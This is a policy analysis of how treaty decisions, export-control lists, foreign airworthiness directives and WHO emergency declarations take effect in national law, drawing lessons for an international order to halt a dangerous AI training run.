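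The most direct criticism came from Duncan Hollis, a law professor who had been a lawyer for the American delegation during the exemption negotiations. In his blog post *NRDC v. EPA* on Opinio Juris, he objected that the court had considered only two possibilities, a political commitment or a rule that judges enforce. A decision can also bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its courts, as WTO rulings do. Randolph had relied on the other parties' failure to start non-compliance proceedings against the United States, but Hollis thought this might just mean they believed EPA had complied. He feared that EPA could now ignore even the tonnage limits without legal consequences at home.

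John Knox, in a comment on the same post, explained why the middle position was awkward for the court. The Clean Air Act requires exemptions to be consistent with the Protocol, so if the decisions were binding under the Protocol, the statute itself might have made them enforceable, and the court would have faced the constitutional questions again. He also pointed out that the court's doubts apply equally to adjustments, which the Protocol expressly makes binding and which the Senate never votes on either.

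A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), classes the constitutional remarks as dicta, comments that were not needed for the result and do not bind later courts. It also notes that the judges never addressed whether the parties may attach conditions to an exemption or may only approve an amount. The American government's view was that they may only approve an amount. If the court had accepted that view, it could probably have ruled for EPA without casting doubt on the legal status of every decision.

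Hollis is persuasive about the court's reasoning, but the court's result is easier to defend. In section 601, Congress mentioned adjustments and amendments but not decisions, and a court could reasonably hold it to that choice. The link to adjustments is also safer than Knox's point might suggest, because EPA must issue a rule, after public comment, before any company has a new obligation. A statute that attached penalties directly to an international body's vote would lack that protection.

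### HFCs: Congress writes the schedule itself

Congress took a different approach to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs and do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added HFCs to the Protocol and, as an amendment, needed ratification. Before the Senate had voted on it, Congress wrote the cuts into statute through the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of December 2020 (U.S. Code's *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020)). The Act sets the limit at 90% of a historical baseline through 2023, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 and 15% from 2036.

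The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with a declaration that it was not self-executing. In *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, Capito (2022), the senior Republican on the environment committee, supported ratification, arguing that the 2020 Act already contained every power needed and that ratification would give EPA no new ones. Passing the statute before approving the treaty avoids the constitutional problem in *NRDC v. EPA*, because Congress chose the figures. It may also win over senators who distrust international bodies, since they can see in advance everything the treaty will require of companies.

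The drawback is that the statute does not change when the treaty does. If the parties adjusted the HFC schedule, the United States would be bound internationally, but the 2020 Act would not require EPA to follow. EPA can choose to speed up the cuts only if someone petitions for it, and the factors it must consider do not include a change in the Protocol. The stricter-provision rule in section 614 covers only the older ozone chapter of the Clean Air Act. Even when EPA grants a petition, it may not set the limit below the share of the baseline that the country consumed the year before. A similar clause for AI could slow the growth of training but could not stop a training run.

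### A halt that must take effect in days

Neither statute could produce a halt order in time to stop a training run with two months left. The adjustment procedure normally takes a year from proposal to legal effect. The parties can shorten the second six months, but Article 2(9) fixes the first six. After the Copenhagen meeting, EPA took another year to publish its rule.

The Clean Air Act is still the better model for a halt finding, because Congress cannot list future dangerous runs in a statute the way it listed percentages for HFCs. Most of EPA's delay came from work that a halt would not require. EPA had to weigh rival schedules and divide national limits among companies, but a finding that names one developer and one run would leave no limits to divide. An agency could take public comments on the general rules years before any finding, including rules on how a developer must suspend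 a run and secure the saved model. After a finding, the agency would only have to issue the order, which the statute could require within 24 hours.

The statute would need to name halt findings explicitly, as section 601 names adjustments. NRDC relied on a general instruction to act consistently with the treaty, and its argument failed. The prohibition should also apply to "any person", as section 604 does, so that a developer that ignored the order would violate an act of Congress.

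The HFC approach would suit a fixed compute ceiling such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. Congress could enact that number before ratifying anything, and developers could plan around it. If the international body lowered the ceiling, Congress would have to legislate again unless the statute also required an agency to adopt the new limit. An agency with a 24-hour deadline would have almost no discretion, and a developer's lawyers would cite Randolph's constitutional doubts.

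## How do informal export-control lists acquire legal force?

Informal export-control lists acquire legal force when a government copies their entries into a list that its own export law already enforces. The ozone treaty bound the United States before EPA wrote any rules, but many controls on sensitive technology start as political understandings that bind no state in law. An exporter who ignores the resulting national list can still go to prison.

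### An arrangement without a treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that has coordinated controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Dual-use goods are civilian products with military uses, such as certain lasers, chips and software. The members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, Britain and every EU country except Cyprus, but China is not a member.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), is not a treaty. It states that members "will control all items" on two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods, but it leaves every decision on a sale to the country concerned. Under the document, members apply the lists through national law "on the basis of national discretion". It provides no court, dispute procedure or penalty. The WTO describes the group's decisions as "politically binding".

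Members can change the lists only by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry. If one member refuses an export licence, the others can still approve an essentially identical sale. A member that does so less than three years after the refusal has to tell the rest of the group within 60 days, but by then the refusing country's exporter has probably lost the customer.

### From Vienna to three rulebooks

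In December 2021 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced processors. To apply in the United States, such a control must be added to the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security amends by rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets the bureau do this without first inviting public comment.

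The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published a rule on 15 August 2022 that covered this software and three other technologies. The software entry took effect on 14 October, ten months after the agreement. From then on, American companies needed a licence or an applicable exception to send the software to China. The bureau typically takes a year or more to adopt Wassenaar controls, according to the trade lawyers Rapa and Thomas, but it hurried these four because they met a statutory test for emerging technologies. A separate rule put the meeting's remaining decisions into effect in February and March 2023 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes*).

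The EU keeps its list in Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. The Commission updates the annex by delegated regulation, using a power granted by the European Parliament and the Council, either of which can object within two months. The updated annex binds companies directly, as the EU's sanctions regulations do. A Cypriot exporter therefore has to follow controls agreed in an informal group that Cyprus does not belong to.

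After the December 2021 meeting, the Commission adopted its next list on 21 October 2022, a week after the American software entry took effect, and published it on 11 January 2023. This delay is normal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives dates for six list updates since 2021, and each was published nine to thirteen weeks after adoption.

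The same regulation has a faster procedure, but only for removing destinations from the EU's general export licences. The Commission used it against Russia in 2022, adopting the measure on 3 May and publishing it the next day. Parliament and the Council can still object, but the measure applies in the meantime. An EU law on AI halts would need a similar procedure.

Britain gives these lists legal force through secondary legislation, rules that ministers make under powers in an Act of Parliament. Its dual-use list is in a retained copy of an older EU regulation, and its military list is in the Export Control Order 2008. The most recent update covers changes that the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave companies advance notice on 23 October 2026. Ministers laid the regulations before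 Parliament on 3 November, with a start date of 1 December, according to a later version of the notice that the blog Mr. Sanctions reposted.

One of the December 2025 changes concerned ceramic composites, which manufacturers use in parts that must withstand great heat. The software company AEB reported in *Check your material master* (2026) that the EU's new list took effect on 20 November 2026. The list's new entry for ceramic composites reinforced with mullite probably comes from the Wassenaar decision. Based on those dates, the change took 50 weeks to become law in the EU and was due to take almost 52 in Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's dual-use rules, so the new list was due to apply to exporters in Belfast eleven days before it applied to those in Liverpool.

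### When Russia would not agree

Russia remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and could still block changes. According to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), members still adopted new controls that December on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor. By 2024, though, they could agree on only a few changes, which the European Commission blamed on Russia's behaviour when explaining its 2025 list.

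Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* goes further, claiming that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since the invasion. That overstates it, given what members adopted in 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) also records updated entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment. Members still seem able to agree on technical updates, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on controls for quantum computers and advanced chipmaking, where a new control would matter most.

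France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden stopped waiting and adopted national lists for emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* warns that these lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Under American pressure, the Netherlands also restricted the Dutch company ASML's exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. EU law partly addresses the differences between national lists. The Commission publishes the lists together, most recently in July 2026, and other member states may then require licences for the same items but don't have to, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

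The United States coordinated export controls with partner countries without a vote. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items to match controls that those countries had introduced. The new licence requirements apply worldwide, with an exception for countries that have comparable controls. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this a new "plurilateral" regime, meaning one among a chosen group of states. The exception gives a government a commercial reason to join, because its companies can then buy the American items without waiting for a licence.

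The EU had a legal difficulty that the United States did not. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend the EU control list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in treaties or as members of international control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar decisions are not legally binding, but they help determine what changes the Commission can make to the EU's binding list. If Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, the Commission seemed unable to add it to the EU list.

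The member states worked around this on 23 May 2025 by informing the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control items that the Arrangement had not listed. The Commission treated those commitments as sufficient and added the items through its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), published on 14 November 2025 and in force the next day.

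Article 17 refers to what member states have accepted and does not require a decision by the whole group. The Commission therefore has the better argument against an exporter who objects that the Wassenaar Arrangement itself had decided nothing. Its argument is weaker for Cyprus, which does not belong to the Arrangement and so cannot have accepted anything as a member.

The Commission used the same method in 2026. Its new list combines decisions from the 2025 meetings with extra commitments by member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The additions include equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, and some advanced computing chips. Britain's 2026 regulations also go beyond the Wassenaar changes to cover semiconductor equipment and advanced computing.

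### A list of forbidden training

A government could make a non-binding halt finding enforceable in the same way. A statute would make it an offence to carry out listed kinds of training without a licence, and let an agency add to the list after a finding. No treaty would be necessary. Governments might agree to findings more readily if each could decide whether to enforce them, but a government could then decline to do so when enforcement was most needed.

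Timing would be the most immediate problem. Countries write Wassenaar entries into national law months apart. The gap matters little for goods such as ceramics, but if one country halted a type of AI training in January and another in October, a developer with data centres in both could move the work to the second and finish it there. Common effective dates would help, and so would a power to act before any consultation, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security has.

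Definitions would differ too. Seven EU governments share a single market and a common export regulation, yet they produced seven different lists of emerging technologies. National agencies could just as easily disagree about what counts as training, or how to add up computation spread over several sites.

Under an agreement modelled on Wassenaar, nobody could sue a government for declining to list the training. Other members could complain, but a developer that had stopped would have no claim against a foreign rival that had not. NRDC lost its case over methyl bromide, but it could at least sue under a statute that required consistency with the ozone treaty. Wassenaar members also keep the information they exchange confidential, so a developer might struggle to find out why its type of training was listed.

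Like-minded states could still act when consensus failed, but with less effect than in export control. Although a few countries can keep advanced chipmaking machines from much of the world because their companies make them, they cannot halt a training run in a country outside the group. If the United States refused to act on a finding, European governments and Japan could withhold chipmaking equipment in response, but this would not stop a run with two months left, because the developer would already have its chips.

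### Why export controls do not stop training at home

Existing export lists regulate transfers, so they cannot themselves serve as halt orders. The EU regulation requires authorisation to export a listed item, and its controls extend to transit through the EU and brokering between foreign countries. American law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country" transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. An American engineer can use the listed chip-design software in California without a licence. If the government listed a dangerous AI model in the same way, its developer could finish training it in Texas and would need permission only to send it abroad.

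Export law does restrict one domestic activity. A company generally needs authorisation to release controlled technology to foreign nationals, even inside the United States, according to Kelley Drye's *U.S. implements new export controls on emerging and foundational technologies*. This could disrupt a developer with many foreign researchers, but the developer could still continue the training run with citizens and permanent residents.

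Governments can also use export law to restrict training in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Its stated aim is to keep those companies from training advanced models on American technology. The rule works through chip exporters and data-centre operators, and it leaves an American developer free to train on its own chips at home. (An export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026 was addressed to an American developer, but it too relied on powers over exports.)

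In a halt, export controls would be most useful for securing the partly trained model. An official with power to amend the list could make it an offence to send a saved copy abroad without a licence. This would not cover a model the developer had already published, because the EU list exempts software "in the public domain" and American law has a similar exemption.

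## How do foreign airworthiness directives and ICAO standards enter national law?

ICAO standards enter national law when each country writes them into its own aviation rules. A foreign airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or ground a type of aircraft, enters when the national regulator adopts it, which happens automatically in the EU. Unlike export lists, these standards and directives restrict what companies do at home. Regulators have turned a foreign directive into an enforceable national order within a day, about as fast as an AI halt would require.

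### Standards that a state may decline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Article 37 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires it to adopt standards on matters such as pilot licensing and airworthiness. Article 54 assigns this task to its Council, which publishes the standards as annexes to the convention. An annex needs a two-thirds vote of the Council and then takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of member states registers disapproval.

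A government can therefore be outvoted, but it does not have to comply. Under Article 38, a state whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO immediately, but it does not need approval for the difference. Each state must either apply the standards or report its differences, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. The duty to notify does not extend to recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. The main exception is the airspace over the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air and states cannot choose to differ.

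An airline has to obey an ICAO standard only once it is in national or EU law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (2002), since replaced, one purpose of common EU rules was to ensure that member states met their obligations under the Chicago Convention.

Albisinni (2022) finds ICAO standards highly effective for rules that are not formally binding. Access to foreign markets probably explains part of this. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness, but only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's safety oversight standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until September 2023.

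An AI treaty could use the same arrangement for technical standards, such as how to count the computation in a training run. It would work badly for halt findings, because the developer's government could notify a difference and let the run finish.

### From a European directive to an American one

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft. The authority responsible for the aircraft's design, known as the state of design, takes the lead. This is the FAA for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. Under Annex 8 to the convention, that authority must send its directives to every country with the affected aircraft on its register. Each recipient must "assess the information received and take appropriate action", so it must consider the directive but need not copy it.

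In the United States, a foreign directive has no force until the FAA issues its own. Under Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002), the FAA must first find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The FAA's directive is a legally enforceable rule, and an operator that ignores it commits a new violation with every flight.

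The FAA has to make both findings itself, but it presumes that the foreign authority is right. Under FAA's *Airworthiness Directive Process for Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information* (2006), an internal order still in force, engineers are to accept the foreign finding of an unsafe condition unless they have data against it. They can quote the foreign text to save time. If they think the remedy is too weak, they raise this with the foreign authority, and if that fails, the FAA can impose its own remedy. The order sets a target of acting on 70% of foreign directives within 45 working days, although in ordinary cases acting means only publishing a proposal for comment.

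In an emergency the FAA can be much faster. On 28 November 2025, EASA issued an emergency directive on a flight-control computer in the Airbus A320 family, after one aircraft pitched down without a command from its pilots. The FAA issued its own emergency directive the same day. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) shows that the agency had little to write, because American operators had to comply with the European directive, apart from four exceptions that mostly adjusted dates and definitions.

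The order bound each American owner and operator on receipt. The FAA published it in the Federal Register and invited comments only on 5 January 2026. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, lets an agency skip prior public comment for "good cause". The FAA cited the danger that a malfunction could overstress the aircraft in flight.

Compliance was also cheap. ch-aviation (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed the fix, which on newer ones was a software change taking a few hours at most. The FAA put the labour cost at $255 for each of roughly 550 American aircraft, but had no figure for parts. A directive that cost each operator hundreds of millions of dollars would meet more resistance, and the operators' lawyers would examine the claim of good cause more closely.

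Under EASA's *Decision N° 2019/018/ED* (2019), a directive from a foreign state of design applies in the EU from its effective date, without a second directive, "unless the Agency adopts a different Decision". EASA's *FAQ n.19480* (2019) explains that the agency can issue its own version or declare that it will not adopt the foreign one. The European system is automatic incorporation, like Britain's treatment of UN sanctions lists, except that the decision comes from another country's regulator and EASA can reject it. The American system is closer to a duty to act, but the FAA may conclude that no directive is necessary.

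### The 737 MAX in March 2019

Under both systems, the state of design is expected to act first. But the United States, the state of design for the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded the aircraft after more than forty other countries had done so. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and the FAA responded by ordering changes to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

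At 9 a.m. the next day, China's regulator issued a notice asking its airlines to stop flying the MAX 8 by 6 p.m., according to Business Traveller (2019). The notice covered 96 aircraft, and Indonesia announced a suspension from 12 March (Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019)). On the 11th, the FAA told other authorities about its continuing safety work in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), but left the aircraft flying. By the end of the 12th, Flight Safety Foundation's list of suspensions included Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore.

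EASA acted at 19:00 UTC that day with two orders. The first, an airworthiness directive, grounded aircraft under the responsibility of EU states and the other countries in the EASA system. The EU already had a rule adopting foreign directives automatically, but the FAA had issued no grounding to adopt, so EASA had to use its own power to deal with unsafe conditions. The revised version, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019), lists the corresponding foreign directive as "None". The second order, EASA's *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), barred foreign airlines from commercial MAX flights into, within or out of the EU. EASA issued it under a different power, Article 76(6) of the EU's 2018 aviation regulation.

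India closed its airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March (Aviation Week's *Global Regulatory Update, March 17-23, 2019* (2019)), and Canada acted the same day. The FAA issued its own order within hours. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) relied on 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets the agency's head issue orders that take effect immediately in an aviation safety emergency. The order barred American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and barred everyone from flying it in American territory. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

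Regulators acted at different times mainly because they required different amounts of evidence. EASA grounded the 737 MAX because it could not rule out that the crashes had similar causes. China's regulator cited "zero tolerance for safety hazards". The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (2019), which suspended the larger MAX 9 from 14 March, saw no clear measures by the manufacturer or the state of design to manage the risk. The FAA waited for evidence linking the crashes, and found it on 13 March in wreckage from Ethiopia and refined satellite data on the flight path.

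The FAA had also certified the design and had been reaffirming its safety. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described its order as a retreat. A regulator may be slow to doubt its own approval, although EASA had approved the MAX too and acted a day earlier. A halt statute should therefore specify how much evidence an official needs. For an AI model, the evidence to meet a "has found a link" standard could arrive weeks after the evidence to meet a "cannot exclude" standard, and the run would continue in the meantime.

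### The DC-10 and the limits of a national ban

Authorities may ground aircraft on their own registers, but several countries barred every MAX from their airspace, whoever operated it. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* notes that this appeared to contradict Article 33. An American court ruled on the question in 1981, in a case about another crash.

In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing all 271 people on board. The FAA grounded American DC-10s and, on 6 June, barred foreign ones from American airspace. European authorities agreed on an inspection programme and restored their aircraft's certificates later that month, but the FAA kept its ban until 13 July. Several European airlines sued. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (Robb, 1981), a federal appeals court held that Article 33 was self-executing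 and that the ban had been unlawful. The FAA could reject a foreign certificate only if the issuing country had fallen below ICAO's minimum standards, which the FAA had never alleged.

The government argued that the case was moot because the ban had ended. The court disagreed because such orders usually end before a court can review them, and the airlines could expect another. A developer might use the court's reasoning to challenge a brief halt after it ends.

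The airlines could also rely on a statute that required the FAA to act consistently with treaty obligations, much as the Clean Air Act required consistency with the ozone treaty in *NRDC v. EPA*. The airlines succeeded where NRDC later failed, probably because the rule they relied on was in the treaty itself and not in a later decision by its parties. The airlines' ruling predates *Medellín*, so a court might now be less willing to call Article 33 self-executing, but the statutory duty remains.

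The FAA's 2019 order seems open to the same objection, because the FAA applied it to foreign aircraft without accusing any government of falling below the minimum. Most of those governments had already grounded the MAX, so their airlines had little reason to sue. An AI treaty that required countries to recognise each other's safety approvals could similarly give developers a legal argument against a halt.

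### Separate decisions to return

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. It had proposed a directive in August, taken public comments and approved a changed design. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) allowed American aircraft to return only after the required repairs, maintenance and pilot training. For foreign aircraft, the FAA would now rely on Article 33 and Annex 8, restricting access if the country of registration did not require the new design or something equally safe. This approach is much closer to what the court demanded in 1981.

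Other regulators did not simply follow.

| Authority | Stopped MAX flights | Cleared their return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 12 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| EASA | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| India | 13 March 2019 | August 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

EASA and Canada reviewed the changes to the Boeing 737 MAX themselves. Both let pilots silence a distracting stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not allowed. EASA issued its own directive in place of the American one. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA decided to let it fly again.

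National regulators might be just as reluctant to lift a halt together. If each had to be satisfied separately, the halt would end on different dates in different countries, and staggered dates are already a weakness of export controls. A statute could instead end the national order when the international body withdrew its finding, but a government that distrusted the body would want to keep its own order in force.

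### What a halt on AI training would lack

Aviation regulators can suspend the permissions that companies need to operate. In the United States and the EU, an AI developer needs no licence to begin a training run, so officials have none to suspend. Proposals for AI licensing and emergency orders would change this. Without a licence to suspend, officials would have to enforce a halt order through fines, injunctions or prosecution, and a company that had already invested $600 million might risk a fine.

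AI regulators also lack aviation's shared technical vocabulary. The A320 directive identified aircraft by model and the faulty computer by type, so American and European mechanics could tell which aircraft it covered. AI regulators could describe a compute ceiling just as precisely, but they couldn't do the same for a dangerous capability because they have no agreed test for one.

Mutual trust may take longest to build. The FAA presumes that foreign findings are right because it has bilateral agreements with the authorities that make them, and its engineers can ask those authorities for data. National AI institutes have tested models together, but they have no comparable system for turning one another's findings into orders. The United States and China, whose developers matter most, would start with very little. Even regulators with decades of cooperation will still repeat each other's work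 after a serious failure, as they did with the MAX.

Even with all three, foreign regulators would have less power over a training run than they had over the MAX. They could protect their own airports and airspace by refusing the aircraft entry, without waiting for the FAA. A training run stays in its data centre, and banning the finished model from a foreign market would not stop the run, so a delay by the developer's home government would matter far more than the FAA's two-day delay did.

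Two exceptions in the aviation orders would still be useful in a halt order. The FAA let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and a halt order could similarly let a developer save the model before shutting down the run. The FAA also allowed test flights without passengers so that Boeing could develop and prove a repair. A halted developer would need similar permission to run safety tests on the saved model, with a limit on computation so that the tests did not become more training.

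## What domestic effect does a WHO emergency declaration have?

An emergency declaration by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has no domestic effect by itself. Some national laws make it one of several grounds on which officials may act, while others only require officials to consult the WHO. The declaration comes with advice that governments are free to ignore, so it is the closest existing parallel to an international finding that only recommends a halt.

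### How the Director-General declares an emergency

The WHO can declare emergencies under the International Health Regulations, which bind its member states unless they reject the regulations in time. Article 12 lets the Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern" for an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

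The Director-General must first consult the country where the event is happening. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its view, but the Director-General makes the final decision. Governments don't vote, so the procedure can be very fast. On 17 May 2026 the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only ten confirmed cases at that point, but 246 suspected ones. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this type of Ebola. According to WHO (2026), it was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

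The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations only after declaring an emergency (ASIL, 2024). The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. In May 2026, WHO's temporary recommendations called on Congo and Uganda to declare health emergencies "in accordance with domestic laws, and as appropriate" (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), so even the two countries with confirmed cases could decide for themselves.

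Under Article 43 of the Regulations, a state that goes further than the WHO's advice and significantly disrupts international travel must inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain its scientific reasons. The Regulations provide no penalty for a state that fails to do so.

### The American quarantine rule

In the United States, a WHO declaration helps determine whom the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may detain. The CDC can quarantine people who have been exposed to certain diseases but are not yet infectious, provided the disease would probably cause a "public health emergency" if they passed it on. The federal regulation 42 CFR 70.1, reproduced in eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine*, defines that term in five alternative ways. Two depend on decisions by American officials. The other three cover outbreaks that a country has reported to the WHO as a possible international emergency,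 that the WHO's Director-General has declared to be one, or for which the Director-General has issued recommendations.

A declaration is therefore enough to meet the definition, but not required. It does not by itself allow the CDC to detain anyone. The disease must also be on a list set by the President, and the CDC must reasonably believe that the person is infected and could carry the disease between states. *Control of Communicable Diseases* (CDC, 2017) gives the example of Zika, which the WHO had declared an emergency. Zika was not on the President's list, so the CDC could not quarantine anyone for it.

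Critics of the rule complained that it gave up American sovereignty. The CDC replied that a WHO declaration was "only one way" to define an emergency and that it would continue to make its own decisions. The attorneys general of fifteen states still asked the health department to delete the three definitions that refer to the WHO. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking* argues that the text lets the CDC rely on the WHO's judgement alone, and that even a foreign government's report to the WHO can meet the definition. It adds that the CDC would lose nothing by deleting the definitions if it really intended to decide for itself.

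The states read the rule's text correctly, and their petition also raises a nondelegation objection. But the rule leaves detention to the CDC's discretion, so a WHO declaration never obliges the agency to detain anyone.

### The EU and Germany

A WHO declaration does not oblige the EU to recognise an emergency of its own. Under Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border health threats, the European Commission "may" recognise a public health emergency at EU level after considering expert advice. It must first share its analysis and intentions with the WHO, but it needs neither a WHO declaration nor the WHO's consent. If the WHO has already declared an emergency, EU risk assessments must take account of any relevant information the WHO provides.

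When the Commission recognises an emergency, this makes available special rules for medicines and medical devices, joint purchasing and the monitoring of shortages. It does not close any business. An older EU regulation on medicines, from 2006, offers a faster approval route to drugs for emergencies that either the WHO or the EU has recognised. A WHO declaration can therefore be enough for a drug to qualify, without EU recognition.

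Germany's Infection Protection Act gives the declaration a more prominent role. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, may find an "epidemic situation of national significance" if public health across the country is in serious danger for either of two reasons. One is that the WHO has declared an international emergency and a dangerous disease threatens to enter Germany. The other is that such a disease is spreading, or threatens to spread, across several German states. The Bundestag can therefore act without a WHO declaration, and it must still vote when there is one.

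The German example is closer to a halt order than the American one because it affected businesses. From November 2020, while the Bundestag's finding was in force, state governments could use a special COVID-19 clause to close shops and restaurants. Parliament added the reference to the WHO in the same month. In June 2020, *Vorliegen einer epidemischen Lage von nationaler Tragweite*, a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), had examined what the undefined phrase "epidemic situation of national significance" meant.

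### What governments did in 2020

The WHO's Emergency Committee was divided over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. The WHO's Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, after China had locked down Wuhan. Other governments took their main emergency measures at very different times.

| Date in 2020 | National measure | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Italy declares a state of emergency | 1 |
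| 31 January | US health secretary declares a public health emergency | 1 |
| 10 March | Italy's national lockdown begins | 40 |
| 14 March | Spain declares a state of alarm | 44 |
| 20 March | US rule on suspending entry takes effect | 50 |
| 25 March | Bundestag finds a national epidemic emergency | 55 |
| 7 April | Japan declares a state of emergency | 68 |

Italy's decree cited the WHO declaration, but the government waited almost six more weeks before confining people to their homes. The United States amended its quarantine rules for arriving travellers on 12 February, according to GAO's *Expiration of Interim Final Rule* (2026). It gained the power to suspend entry on health grounds five weeks later, through the rule described in GAO's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine*. In Germany, the Bundestag had to create the legal power to make its finding before it could do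 so, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages.

Most of the strict measures followed 11 March, when Tedros first called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time. Governments were probably reacting mainly to full hospitals in northern Italy, so the dates are not evidence that either this announcement or the earlier emergency declaration caused the measures. But the delay after the declaration shows that governments could treat the WHO's highest formal alarm as a reason to wait and see.

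Governments were much quicker to restrict travel, which the WHO had advised against. By 7 February 2020 the WHO had identified 72 states with travel restrictions, and fewer than a third of them had reported the measures to it. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 countries also exceeded or disregarded the WHO's advice during the West African Ebola epidemic, and that 43 of them barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola.

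### A new top tier, and an American exit

In June 2024 WHO members amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Council of the EU's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* defines this as an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that requires rapid international action and is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

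The new "pandemic emergency" tier gives the WHO no power to order anything. It also should not change how older national laws that refer to a "public health emergency of international concern" apply, because a pandemic emergency is still one of those.

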